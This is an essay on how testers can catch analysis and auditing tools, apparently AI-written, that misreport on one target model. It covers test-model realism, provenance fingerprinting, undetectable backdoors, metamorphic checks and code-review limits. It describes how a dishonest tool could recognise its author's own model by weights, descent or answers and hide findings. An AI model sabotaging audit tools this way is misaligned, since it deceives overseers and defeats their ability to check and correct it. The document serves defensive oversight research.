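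Arcadia also found damage to reasoning and instruction-following in many public test models. One AuditBench model used its reasoning section properly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original. An AuditBench author replied that this was probably because the team had deliberately trained its models without reasoning, and that the team's main results came from the larger Llama models. The reply doesn't explain the leaked documents.

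Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak. A model trained to be poetic or flattering will naturally follow some instructions less exactly, and scores on a general knowledge test had fallen only slightly. But the commenter agreed that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for a good test of auditing. This seems a fair reading, and conspicuousness is what matters when testing an untrusted tool, because a test model can be a good assistant and still be easy to recognise.

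A third reply came from a small group of independent researchers, who had found similar leaks in many public test models outside AuditBench. Their method has the test model continue many short openings, then ranks the completions by how much less probable they are under a trusted model than under the test model. Completions that reveal the planted behaviour often appear in the top 10 or 100, and some copy training documents word for word. The group says that on AuditBench, an auditor given the top completions found the behaviour in 73% of cases on average, more than with any other tool tried so far. That result was unpublished when they described it.

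The method is useful to an honest auditor, but its success on test models may not carry over to real ones, because a model that had learned to deceive during ordinary training would have no documents about its deception to repeat.

### How far good results carry over

Total variation distance, d, measures how much the test and real populations differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of models, so it is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they have no models in common. If F is the set of models on which the tool misreports, the tool's misreport rate is T(F) in the test population and R(F) in the real one. By the definition of d, R(F) ≤ T(F) + d, however the tool's author chose F. As with other random tests, the misreport rate in use can therefore exceed the rate in testing by at most d.

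Suppose the only visible difference between models is how strong a fine-tuning trace they have:

| Trace | Real models | Test population A | Test population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Weak | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| None | 50% | 20% | 0% |

For population A, d is 0.3, half the sum of the differences between the columns. A tool that misreports on every model that has no trace is wrong on 50% of real models and 20% of test models, so it reaches the limit exactly, but it would soon fail a test.

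For population B, d is 0.5, and the same tool would be wrong on half of all real models and still pass every test. None of the tests could expose the fault because the tester made no models without a trace.

Population A gives a much stronger guarantee than d alone implies. Every type of model is at least 0.4 times as common there as among real models, so T(F) is at least 0.4 · R(F) for any tool that has access only to the trace. If a tool passes 3,000 tests, the tester can be 95% confident that T(F) is below 0.1%, and therefore that R(F) is below 0.25%. Including some test models of every type in use may thus help more than getting the proportions exactly right.

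When the tool has only one target, the real population is that single model, so d is 1 unless the test models include the target itself. However, a tester may be able to plant a known behaviour in a copy of the target.

### What a classifier can and cannot show

Nobody can calculate d for real language models, but a tester can show that it is large by training a classifier to tell test models from real ones. Let C be the set of models that the classifier labels "real". Its balanced accuracy, b, is the average of its accuracy on the two populations:

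b = ½ · [R(C) + 1 − T(C)]

Since R(C) − T(C) is at most d, b is at most ½ · (1 + d), and so

d ≥ 2b − 1.

If a classifier can tell test models from real ones with 60% balanced accuracy, d is at least 0.2. The tester has to measure this accuracy on enough models that the classifier did not see in training. With 56 test models and 56 real ones, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so it shows only that d is at least about 0.02.

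A failed classifier doesn't show that d is small, since another classifier might succeed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested ten ways of making a model reveal a hidden behaviour on five models that had one and five matched controls that didn't. An AI judge looked at 100 completions from each model for each method, and found signs of the behaviour about equally often in both groups. The groups still differed, because the researchers had built them to. A tool that reads weights or activations might find what these prompts missed.

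A classifier's accuracy on single answers can also understate how well a tool could tell test models from real ones, because the tool can run the model many times. Suppose a classifier is right about 60% of the time on single answers, whichever model they come from. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues' classifier judged single pieces of reasoning, so a result only slightly above chance would be weak evidence that a tool couldn't tell the models apart.

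### Building, mixing and checking test models

A tester who wants test models that a tool can't easily recognise could proceed like this:

1. Collect real models of the kind that the tool will analyse, including earlier versions of the target if possible. They provide both starting points and a standard of comparison.
2. Plant each behaviour in several ways and in several model families. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) did this so that the marks of one training process couldn't explain its results. If the original training data are available, mix the behaviour into ordinary post-training. Otherwise, distillation is a good substitute.
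3. Train a control for each test model in the same way, but on harmless material. A tool that merely detects extra training will then get the controls wrong.
4. Measure how often the planted behaviour appears when it should and when it shouldn't. If it hardly ever appears, a tool that misses it may not be at fault.
5. Move the weights part of the way back towards the original model. Wang and colleagues multiplied the change made by training by a number q between 0 and 1. In one model with an age bias, the bias was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as after full training, but at 0.6 it was too rare. Lowering q also brought medical accuracy and reasoning style closer to the original's.
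6. Give all the models the same file format, numerical precision and style of name, and remove revealing instructions such as the one about PRISM-4.
7. Ask people or AI systems that had no part in writing the tool to build classifiers from the models' weights, activations, gradients and answers. Fix the marks they find, but keep some classifiers aside for a final check. Both Wang's group and Arcadia warn that Goodhart's law may apply to measures of realism.
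8. Mix the test models, controls and real models in random order and run the tool on each in the same sealed environment. Record the results separately for each type.

The last step may show that the tool does worse on the more realistic test models. That is a reason to examine the tool more closely, but honest tools often do worse on these models too. A tool can also do better on more realistic models. When Wang and colleagues studied 19 models from Szablewski's collection, one simple tool tended to work better on models whose general abilities had suffered least in training.

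### What realism costs

| Type of test model | What the tester knows | Known marks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled from a program | Every step of the computation | Mostly zero weights | Writing the program |
| Trained to imitate a compiled network | Which parts do the work | Tiny size, small gradients | Usually 1 to 8 hours on one graphics processor |
| Narrowly fine-tuned | The planted behaviour | Activation traces, leaked documents | Thousands of training examples |
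| Distilled from a fine-tuned model | The planted behaviour | Weaker activation traces | Training two models |
| Behaviour mixed into ordinary post-training | The planted behaviour | Often weaker activation traces | Repeating a post-training stage with the original data |

As test models become more realistic, the tester usually knows less about them. The tester knows what every unit does in a compiled network, but knows only which behaviour was trained into a fine-tuned model. If a tool wrongly reports which units produce that behaviour, the tester has no correct answer to compare the report with.

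The known answers about a test model may be partly wrong or incomplete. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of replacing them with values from another input, the output was affected by some parts of the model that should have had no role. They say the answers may therefore not be entirely true, although many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove faults that their original model already had, so a tool that reports a behaviour they didn't plan may be correct.

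Mixing a behaviour into ordinary post-training requires data that most companies keep private. The company that trained the target could do it, at considerable expense, but an outside tester would usually have to rely on distillation. Szablewski and colleagues showed that distillation hides quirks well in models of about a billion parameters, but they say the work still needs repeating with larger models and more serious behaviours.

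Test models that are easy to make, such as compiled networks, are still useful for finding unintentional bugs, because a tool with such a bug is likely to fail on them too. A tester can run hundreds of these first and use the harder-to-make models only on tools that pass.

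## Tools that misreport on one model or one rare input

Diesel car software is the best-known case of a program that passed an official test and behaved differently elsewhere. Before a manufacturer could sell a new model in the European Union, the car had to pass a laboratory emissions test, running on rollers and following a fixed speed profile. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) explain that regulators relied on this one procedure, which made it trivial for engineers to write software that recognised the test and switched off the exhaust cleaning at other times. Manufacturers put such software in millions of cars over more than ten years.

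Measurements on ordinary roads exposed the deception because the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides there than in the laboratory. An exhaust sensor measures emissions correctly on any road, but no instrument shows whether an analysis tool's report on its target is right. The tester can only compare the report with other reports and with the target's behaviour.

### Why standard inputs are not enough

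In *Facets of Software Doping* (2018), Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues use "software doping" to mean hidden functions that a manufacturer adds to favour someone against the interests of the user or society. Their examples include printers that reject compatible cartridges from other companies, and phones that run faster when they detect a speed test. They leave intention out of their definitions because it is hard to establish. For example, an Apple update that disabled iPhones repaired by unofficial shops looked deliberate but turned out to be a mistake, which Apple later fixed.

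*Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) gives the formal definitions. In the simplest useful one, a printer's program is clean if it prints any standard document in the same way with every compatible cartridge. This is a metamorphic relation, and it exposes a printer that rejects other companies' cartridges. It does not expose the cars, because their standard inputs are the conditions of the laboratory test, under which the doped software behaves properly. The definition does not restrict what the software does on any other input.

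Robust cleanness extends the requirement to inputs near the standard ones. A program is robustly clean if its output on any input within distance κᵢ of a standard input differs by at most κₒ from its output on that standard input.

D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate this with a toy engine. The input is the throttle position x, which ranges from 0 to 2, but the laboratory only tests positions up to 1. The emissions are x³ divided by twice the dose of cleaning fluid. An honest program injects a dose of x², so the emissions are x/2. The doped program does the same up to 1 but injects a dose of only x above that, so the emissions become x²/2.

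| Throttle | Honest program | Doped program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

They set κᵢ to 2 and κₒ to 1. The honest program's outputs all lie between 0 and 1, so no two differ by more than 1. The doped program's outputs at 1 and 2 differ by 1.5, which violates the definition.

The doped program can still cheat within these tolerances. At a throttle of 1.2 it emits 0.72, which is 20% more than the honest program, but a test there would pass because 0.72 is within 1 of every standard output. A third definition prevents this by tying the permitted difference between outputs to the distance between the inputs. Suppose the outputs may differ by at most half that distance. The honest program always satisfies this rule, and the doped one violates it at every throttle above 1. For example, the inputs 1 and 1.2 are 0.2 apart, so their outputs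 may differ by at most 0.1, but the doped program's outputs differ by 0.22.

### Searching for an input that fails

For a real car, the input is a whole drive, not a single number. Biewer and colleagues treat the standard drives, the distance measures and the tolerances as a contract between manufacturer and user. The tester may vary the official drive, and for as long as the varied drive stays close to the official one, its emissions must stay close to the official emissions.

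There are far too many such drives to try them all, so they use a guided search:

1. Run a drive and calculate its margin, meaning how far the result is from violating the contract.
2. Alter the drive slightly and calculate the new margin.
3. If the margin has shrunk, continue from the altered drive. If it has grown by m, continue from the altered drive with probability exp(−βm), where β is a setting, and otherwise go back. Occasionally accepting a worse drive keeps the search from getting stuck.
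4. Stop when the margin reaches zero or less.

The search works best when the margin shrinks gradually as inputs get closer to causing a violation. If a program changes its output only when an exact condition holds, the margin doesn't shrink beforehand, and the search is probably little better than drawing inputs at random.

Robust cleanness is also difficult to apply to an analysis tool. If the standard inputs are test models with known answers, the contract doesn't cover a target far from all of them. If the tester makes the target the standard input instead, the standard output is the tool's report on the target, which is what they doubt.

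The tolerances are also harder to justify. A short round of fine-tuning can give a model a hidden behaviour while barely changing its weights, so a correct verdict may change abruptly between two nearly identical models. Tolerances for the scoring tool are easier to justify, because algebra determines how much each score should change.

### Could a tool recognise its author's own model?

A tester may well ask an AI system for a tool to analyse that same system, or a successor trained from the same weights. A tool built to protect the model has to recognise it. If the tester removes revealing file names, the tool can still read the weights and run the model. Research on provenance, or which models descend from which, shows how much the weights and behaviour reveal about a model's identity. Developers mostly want this research for catching unlicensed copies.

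*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test from two models' weights whether they started from independent random weights. The method pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, each unit tends to pair with the unit in the same position. If they are independent, the pairing looks like a random shuffle. The test calculates how probable such an orderly pairing would be by chance, so its false-alarm rate is known exactly.

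They tried the method on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with probabilities too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had received 750 billion tokens of further training, over a third as many as the original model was trained on.

Renumbering the hidden units defeats this test, because the pairing no longer follows the original order. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. Each hidden unit in these models has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who renumbers the units must move both sets together or the model's output will change. The second test pairs the units using one set, pairs them again using the other, and checks whether the pairings agree. It still identified related models after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Its false-alarm rate is not proven, but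 looked right on 141 independent pairs.

A tool that compared weights this way would recognise the target model and its fine-tuned descendants almost without error. The tool's author would first need some record of the target's weights. An AI system doesn't ordinarily have a record of its own weights, though one working inside the company that trained it might.

Other methods need only the suspect model's outputs. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, choose 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives. In one example, a fine-tuned version of the original matched its answers on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model matched them on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of the related pairs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs the original model's numerical scores for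 each possible answer, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it on anyone trying to avoid detection.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the words that two models consider most probable after each of 250 short prompts. A related pair scored higher than an unrelated one about 90% of the time, or 87% with only the top five words. The method is worse at identifying a model's exact parent. For five models with a known parent, the parent was always among the two closest of 33 candidates but was the closest only once.

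Models remember recent training examples better than early ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to examples the original model saw later in training. Because developers shuffle the data at random, an unrelated model shows this pattern only by chance, and the false-alarm rate is again exact. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of such a strong result arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The method requires the original's training data in order, which few outsiders have.

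The error rates also affect the chance of catching a dishonest tool. A tool that recognised its target with a 1% false-alarm rate would also misreport on about 1% of unrelated models. A tester who ran it on 300 varied models with known answers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that it misreports. If the tool recognised its target by its weights, it might have no false alarms.

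### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Random tests are likely to miss a rare enough trigger, though a cleverer search might find it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for a classifier trained by someone else, sometimes no practical search can find the trigger. Their proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

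Under this assumption, a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a trigger that works for whoever holds a secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that only runs the classifier can find any input on which it differs from the honest version. An efficient algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An unlimited search would find the trigger, but nobody could carry one out.

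Inspecting the weights might still reveal this kind of trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple types of network with one hidden layer: even with all the weights and the training data, no efficient algorithm can tell whether the network has a trigger. The proof needs further assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to any training method followed by a step that scrambles the network, under even stronger assumptions. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), constructions that depend on such scrambling "remain far from practical".

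These theorems rule out a general method for certifying a learned component by testing it. They don't show that every trigger is undetectable, or that an AI author could build an undetectable one. Three features of the result also limit what it implies for analysis tools.

The trigger works only if someone with the key alters the input. An analysis tool's input is the target, so if the tool's author never had access to the target, there may have been nobody who could insert the trigger. This protection disappears if the AI system that wrote the tool also helped to train the target.

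The theorem is also about searching for an unknown input, whereas the tester already has the input that matters. If the tester had an honest version of the tool, they could run both versions on the target and see any misreport immediately. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a misreport on a known target is hard to detect. The difficulty is that the tester has no honest version to compare against, which is the oracle problem.

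Finally, the theorem covers learned components, not ordinary program code. A hidden condition in ordinary code is visible to a careful reader, though it may be difficult to find. Many analysis tools contain a learned part, such as a probe, but the tester can reduce the risk by training that part independently.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a related remedy, in which the trainer proves that it ran a specified training procedure. The tester would also have to control the random numbers, because in the stronger result the trainer tampers only with those. Such proofs take much more computation than the training itself, and they don't help a tester who relies on the tool's author to design the procedure. Further training isn't a dependable remedy either, because the researchers proved that anyone can convert a network into an equivalent one that ordinary training leaves unchanged.

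### Four checks on the target

Since the tester knows which model matters, it makes sense to concentrate the tests on that model. The tester can change the model's weights without changing its function, plant a known behaviour in a copy, examine models close to it, or get a second tool from an unrelated author.

These four checks are proposed defences against a dishonest author. Researchers have tried the underlying techniques for other purposes, and those trials give some idea of how well each check might work.

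What a check exposes depends on how the tool singles out the target:

| How the tool decides when to misreport | Same function, new weights | Planted behaviour | Nearby models | Unrelated author's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It looks for the exact weights | Exposed | Survives | Exposed | Exposed |
| It looks for descent from certain weights, however numbered | Survives | Exposed | Survives | Exposed |
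| It looks for certain answers to set questions | Survives | Usually exposed | Usually survives | Exposed |
| It hides one behaviour in every model | Survives | Exposed if the tester plants that behaviour | Survives | Exposed |

The last column assumes that the second tool is right about the target, which is the weak point of that check.

All four need the same precautions as earlier tests: a fresh copy of the tool for each run, a sealed environment and a random order.

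### Changing the weights but not the function

The tester can check the renumbering and rescaling relations on the target model as well as on small random networks. In the language models that Zhu and colleagues studied, the tester can renumber the hidden units of any layer by moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. The tool's verdict, such as "no hidden behaviour", must then stay the same, and each score must move with its unit. If the results differ, the tester should confirm that the altered model gives the same outputs as the original, apart from rounding, before blaming the tool.

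Suppose a tool hides the role of unit 7 by reporting a score of 0.2 instead of 6. The tester renumbers the layer's units, and unit 7 becomes unit 1,212. If the tool recognises the model only by its exact weights, it now reports 6 for unit 1,212, which contradicts the earlier score and exposes the tool. If it still recognises the model after the renumbering, it can report 0.2 again and pass.

Splitting a unit is a stronger change because it makes the layer larger. In the earlier example with four hidden units, unit 1 has an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 5. The tester replaces it with two copies that have outgoing weights of 2 and 3. The network's output is unchanged, and the copies' correct scores are 2 and 3, which add up to the original 5. The equal-split tool gave unit 1 a score of 1 before the split. Afterward, it divides the total of 3 among four active units, so each copy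 gets 0.75. The copies' scores add up to 1.5 instead of 1, so this check exposes a tool that satisfied the original four relations.

Researchers have tried only the renumbering part of this check. Renumbering defeated the simpler of the two provenance tests that Zhu and colleagues designed, but not the other. It cannot defeat methods that use only outputs, because it leaves the outputs unchanged. The check takes little effort and is worth running, but a pass rules out only the cruder ways of recognising a model.

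### Planting a known behaviour in a copy

The tester can fine-tune a copy of the target to have a chosen behaviour, then require the tool to find it. As with separate test models, the tester also needs a control copy fine-tuned on harmless material. A tool that recognises and clears every descendant of the target will fail this test, because it will also clear the fine-tuned copy and miss the planted behaviour.

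A tool that looks for the exact weights reports correctly on the altered copy and goes undetected. The renumbering check would expose it, so the two checks are much more useful together. To pass both, a tool must recognise the target after renumbering but not after fine-tuning. The provenance methods described above do the opposite, because they were designed to keep recognising a model after fine-tuning. However, a dishonest author might also make the tool look for signs of planting, which narrow fine-tuning often leaves.

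The test can also miss the deception if the tester plants the wrong behaviours. If a tool hid just one of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench and the tester planted five at random, the chance of including the hidden one would be 5 in 14, or about 36%. The tester should therefore begin with the behaviour they most fear finding in the target. Even then, the planted version may differ from one that arose in ordinary training, so the tool may report the first and hide the second.

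AuditBench also comes closest to testing this check. Its AI investigator succeeded only about half the time on the easiest group of models, even with tools that nobody had designed to deceive. A tool that misses a planted behaviour may therefore just be weak, but either way the tester has little reason to trust it when it clears the target.

### Testing around the target

One test based on robust cleanness is to make many small changes to the target's weights and look for a sudden jump in the report. If unit 7 scores about 6 in each of 100 slightly altered copies but 0.2 in the target itself, the report is suspect. If the report is accurate, the target's own behaviour should show a similar jump, which the tester can check.

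The outgoing-weight relation determines exactly how the scoring tool's output may change. No such rule exists for a verdict about hidden behaviour, but the tester can still compare the verdict with measurements. Wang and colleagues weakened a bias by moving a model's weights partway back towards an earlier version. If the tester does the same, a tool that reports on the bias should report less of it.

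Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a similar idea as a defence against triggers in classifiers. The user runs the classifier on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. Two inputs that differ by much less than the noise then get nearly the same average, whoever built the classifier. The defence fails if the trigger changes the input by more than the noise does, and more noise makes the answers less accurate. Someone building a classifier who knows the planned noise level can prepare for it.

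These results concern classifiers' inputs, and robust cleanness was designed for devices such as cars. For analysis tools, the main weakness is a misreport that extends well beyond the target. If the tool gives unit 7 a score of 0.2 in every nearby model, the score doesn't jump between models. A misreport that fades gradually with distance could also stay within the tolerances, as the doped engine did at a throttle of 1.2. Exact relations leave less room for this, so the tester should use them wherever they exist.

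### Comparing with a tool from an unrelated author

A second tool can expose a misreport that the other three checks miss, because comparing two tools doesn't depend on the first one behaving differently on an altered model. The tester has a different author write a tool to answer the same written question, without seeing the first tool, and runs both on the target. If one reports a hidden behaviour and the other doesn't, at least one of them is wrong.

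Agreement between two tools is harder to interpret. Suppose each author has a 5% chance of writing a tool that hides a certain finding. If the chances are independent, both tools hide it 0.25% of the time. If the second tool hides it half the time when the first does, both hide it 2.5% of the time, ten times as often. Honest authors can also make the same errors, as Warmbrand pointed out.

The difficult part is therefore choosing an unrelated author, and a provenance test based on weights isn't enough to show that two models are unrelated. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers. Such models could easily share the same blind spots or aims.

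Wu and colleagues provide some evidence that sharing training data makes two models behave at least as similarly as sharing weights does. On their scale, where 1 means that the most probable words always coincide, models with no known relationship scored 0.22 on average. Models fine-tuned from a known parent scored 0.39 with that parent, and models trained on identical data without sharing any weights scored 0.48. The last two averages cover only three pairs each. Models trained on the same data by different organisations were also much more alike than unrelated models.

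The tester should therefore prefer an author with different training data, not just one from a different company, and can use a similarity score to rule out the closest candidates. A low score doesn't prove that two authors have different aims, but it makes a shared mistake somewhat less likely. The labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues also gives some direct evidence for choosing an author from outside the target's family.

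The comparison also requires both tools to measure the same thing. SHAP and LIME define importance differently, so they can disagree about a model even when both work as designed. A tester who asks only for "the important units" will get disagreements that aren't evidence of deception. A precise request, such as how much the output changes when a given unit is switched off, makes the reports comparable.

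It also makes a disagreement easy to resolve. If one tool gives unit 7 a score of 6 and the other gives it 0.2, the tester can switch off unit 7 in the target and measure the change. Checking every unit this way might take too long, but checking the few on which the tools disagree usually won't. When the tools disagree about whether the target has a hidden aim, no single measurement settles it, so the tester has to examine the evidence behind each verdict.

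## Writing the tool so that hidden conditions can be found

In the four checks on the target, the tester runs the tool and compares its reports but never looks at the code. If the tool departs from the correct calculation only under a certain condition, no test can expose it until an input meets that condition.

Someone reading the tool's code can see the condition without knowing any input that meets it. The three-unit network in the earlier example has 13 weights and biases, which at 32 bits each can take about 10^125 combinations of values. Nobody can test them all, but a program that can score any of these networks fits in ten lines, which a person can read. Readers still miss things, especially in long programs.

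### How well reviewers find sabotage

ASMR-Bench, a benchmark published in 2026, measures how well reviewers detect sabotage in nine machine-learning research codebases. The best AI auditor reached an AUROC of 0.77, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same auditor named the right fix 42% of the time. People assisted by AI did slightly worse.

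An auditor with an AUROC of 0.77 would still make many mistakes. If its suspicion scores for honest and sabotaged code followed two bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 41% of sabotaged codebases while wrongly accusing 10% of honest ones. To catch 90%, it would have to accuse about 59% of the honest ones. Reviewers should do better on a ten-line scoring tool, though, because it is much shorter than a whole research project.

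Reviewers also miss flaws that nobody tried to hide. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had accidentally introduced a security flaw into software such as Firefox or OpenSSL. The best model found 78.1% of the flaws and the worst found 32.5%. All eight missed the same 23. If their errors had been independent, there would have been only about a 5% chance that all eight missed even one flaw in common. Adding a second or third reviewer therefore helps less than one would expect from the individual scores.

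In 68% of the misses, the model reported the wrong problem in a file that contained the flaw. The models found about seven in ten flaws when the cause was in a single file, and fewer than four in ten when it was spread over five or more. Other differences between the flaws may explain part of that drop, but the drop is still a reason to ask for a tool that fits in one file.

A reviewer can also reject bad code for the wrong reason. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, tested the commercial AI reviewer CodeRabbit on 31 unsafe code changes. It blocked 24 but named the flaw in only 16. It named the flaw in none of the 7 cases where the evidence lay outside the changed files, and in only 3 of the 14 where the flaw was something missing, such as a permission check. An analysis tool can also misreport by omission, for example by skipping one type of layer.

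The tester should ask a reviewer to name the exact condition or missing step, not just to say whether the code looks safe. The tester can then often build an input that meets the condition and run the tool on it. If the tool's report is wrong, the tester no longer has to rely on the reviewer's opinion.

### Code that the reviewer never reads

An AI code reviewer consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that selects files for the model and collects its findings. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examines 12 open-source harnesses and identifies 13 kinds of places where a reviewer can miss or discard a real flaw. A fixed rule may exclude the code before the model sees it, or a later step may discard a flaw the model found. The final report often looks the same as a report on clean code.

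A better model doesn't fix this, because the losses happen outside the model. In ordinary use they are accidental, but a hostile author who knows the harness's rules can write code to exploit them, and open-source harnesses publish their rules. Some harnesses share rules, so running several may not help much. Evron did not measure how often these losses occur in real projects, and he looked most closely at the two harnesses he helps maintain. The maintainers have since fixed many of the problems.

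Evron suggests testing a harness by changing code in ways that don't affect its behaviour and checking that the finding stays the same. This is a metamorphic relation for the reviewer, so the test needs no collection of labelled examples. Someone checking an analysis tool could take a copy with a known fault, such as the missing hidden bias, and confirm that the reviewer reports it. They would then change the file name, folder, function names and comments, and run the review again. If the finding disappears, the reviewer's report depends on something other than the code's behaviour.

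People can also miss harmful code when they read it. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) collects entries from contests in which programmers write harmful code that looks innocent. Many entries relied on a few known sources of confusion, such as misleading comments. Wheeler measured the effect of simple precautions on one contest's entries and concluded that a small set of them could reduce the risk significantly. The candidates included automatic reformatting, colouring that sets comments apart, and compiler warnings.

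A cryptography contest was an exception, because many winners exploited technical weaknesses that only a specialist would recognise. Analysis tools are probably similar, since a programmer may read every line correctly and still not notice that the formula is wrong for the question being asked.

### Why no list of rules is enough

Perhaps a program could do the reading instead, using rules that recognise safe code. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that any finite rulebook that never approves an unsafe program must fail to approve some safe ones. The proof applies when every approval comes with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

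The argument builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can confirm that a computation runs forever in every case where it does. For any computation M, we can write a program that runs M and then does something forbidden if M stops. This program is safe exactly when M runs forever. A complete rulebook would approve every safe program of this kind, so it would confirm that M runs forever whenever it does, which Turing showed is impossible.

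One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10^18 but have not proved the conjecture, so nobody can currently certify that the program will never do the forbidden thing, even though it is short and readable.

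Analysis tools normally finish and return a report, but the problem remains. Pérez-Acle also considers programs that always finish, and the rule that they must return 0 for every input. One such program returns 1 for the input n if M stops within n steps, and 0 otherwise. It obeys the rule exactly when M never stops. If 1 stands for a misreport, the same argument shows that no rulebook can recognise every tool that never misreports.

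A separate proposition shows that any bounded test can miss a failure. However many steps a tester watches, some program does the forbidden thing later, and however many inputs the tester tries, some program answers them all but runs forever on another. Adding rules doesn't remove these limits either, because for every sound rulebook of n bits there is a safe program of about n bits that it omits.

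These are worst cases. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every unsafe program whose behaviour could be determined. Violations in random programs rarely take long to appear, but a dishonest author can delay one on purpose.

### Accepting only what can be checked

The tester can avoid classifying every possible program by accepting only those in a set that includes at least one good tool for the job, excludes every bad one, and has a membership test that works. Pérez-Acle proves that such screening is possible whenever a checkable set contains every program the tester must accept and none that they must reject. Linux does something similar with small programs that extend its kernel, running only those that a verifier can prove safe.

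Such a set rejects many safe programs. Pérez-Acle checked every toy program with three to five internal states against a very simple list, under which a program passes only if it contains no forbidden operation. No unsafe program passed. Among the safe programs, 71.9% of those with three states passed, but only 47.3% of those with five.

This drawback seems acceptable for an analysis tool, because the author can rewrite a rejected tool. The tester no longer has to prove that a strange program is dishonest, because they send back any program they can't check.

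### A scoring tool in ten lines

Here is a version of the scoring tool in Python. `W` holds the incoming weights, `b` the hidden biases, `a` the outgoing weights and `x` the input.

```
 1  def scores(W, b, a, x):
 2      result = []
 3      for k in range(len(a)):
 4          z = b[k]
 5          for i in range(len(x)):
 6              z = z + W[k][i] * x[i]
 7          if z < 0:
 8              z = 0
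 9          result.append(a[k] * z)
10      return result
```

A reader can check it against the formula for a correct score, aₖ · ReLU(wₖ · x + bₖ).

1. Line 1 names everything the tool receives. There is no model name or file among the inputs.
2. Line 2 starts an empty list, and line 3 visits each hidden unit once, in order.
3. Lines 4 to 6 start with the unit's bias and add each incoming weight times the matching input number. When they finish, z is wₖ · x + bₖ.
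4. Lines 7 and 8 replace a negative z with zero, which is what ReLU does.
5. Line 9 multiplies z by the outgoing weight and adds the product to the list. Line 10 returns the list.

For the earlier three-unit network and the input (2, 1), the tool returns 6, 0 and −3. Reading the code, unlike that single run, covers every network of this kind and every input, apart from rounding, because no line allows for a special case.

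### Keeping the code small and isolated

First, the tester can ask for a short program in a language without features that make code mean something unexpected, such as the ability to redefine built-in words or create new code while running. The scoring tool uses the built-in words `range` and `len`, and the reading above would be worthless if another file had changed their meaning. Wheeler notes that many entries in one contest redefined built-in words, although the language's developers had added warnings about this shortly before the contest began. He also points out that reviewers can treat hard-to-understand code as untrustworthy for that reason alone.

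The main drawback is that plain loops run much more slowly than optimised libraries, which matters for a model with billions of weights. The tester could use a fast version for routine work and run the plain one for the few reports that affect a release. Some methods are also too complicated for a short program, so the author has to divide them into parts that a reader can check separately.

The next restriction removes the tool's access to the network, the clock and stored state. Its report can then depend only on the inputs it receives, which excludes a condition based on the date, the number of earlier runs or a message from outside. A sealed environment can block all three while the tool runs, or the tool can be written in a language that has no commands for them, which lets a reader rule them out in advance. The restriction also prevents the tool from downloading reference data or saving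 results to avoid repeating work, and a method that uses random numbers must get its seed from the tester.

The author must also declare every library the tool uses, with its exact version, and the tester must be able to rebuild the program. If the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, the tester can confirm that the program they run came only from the code they read. This ties the tester to fixed library versions, so every update requires another review, and a large numerical library may contain far more code than the tool itself.

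A reproducible build still relies on the compiler, the program that translates source code into something a computer can run. A tampered compiler can insert behaviour that the source doesn't contain, even into new copies of itself. To check for this, the tester can compile the compiler's own source with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile that source again, and compare the output with the original compiler. Few testers will do this for a routine tool.

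The fourth restriction hides the model's name and origin from the tool. The tester writes a small loader that reads the model file and passes on only the weights and the layout of the layers. The tool then can't base a hidden condition on a file name, a company name or a description stored with the weights. It also loses some legitimate information, such as a note that one version of a model needs special treatment. This restriction removes only the easiest means of recognition, because the tool can still identify the model from its weights, as the provenance tests showed.

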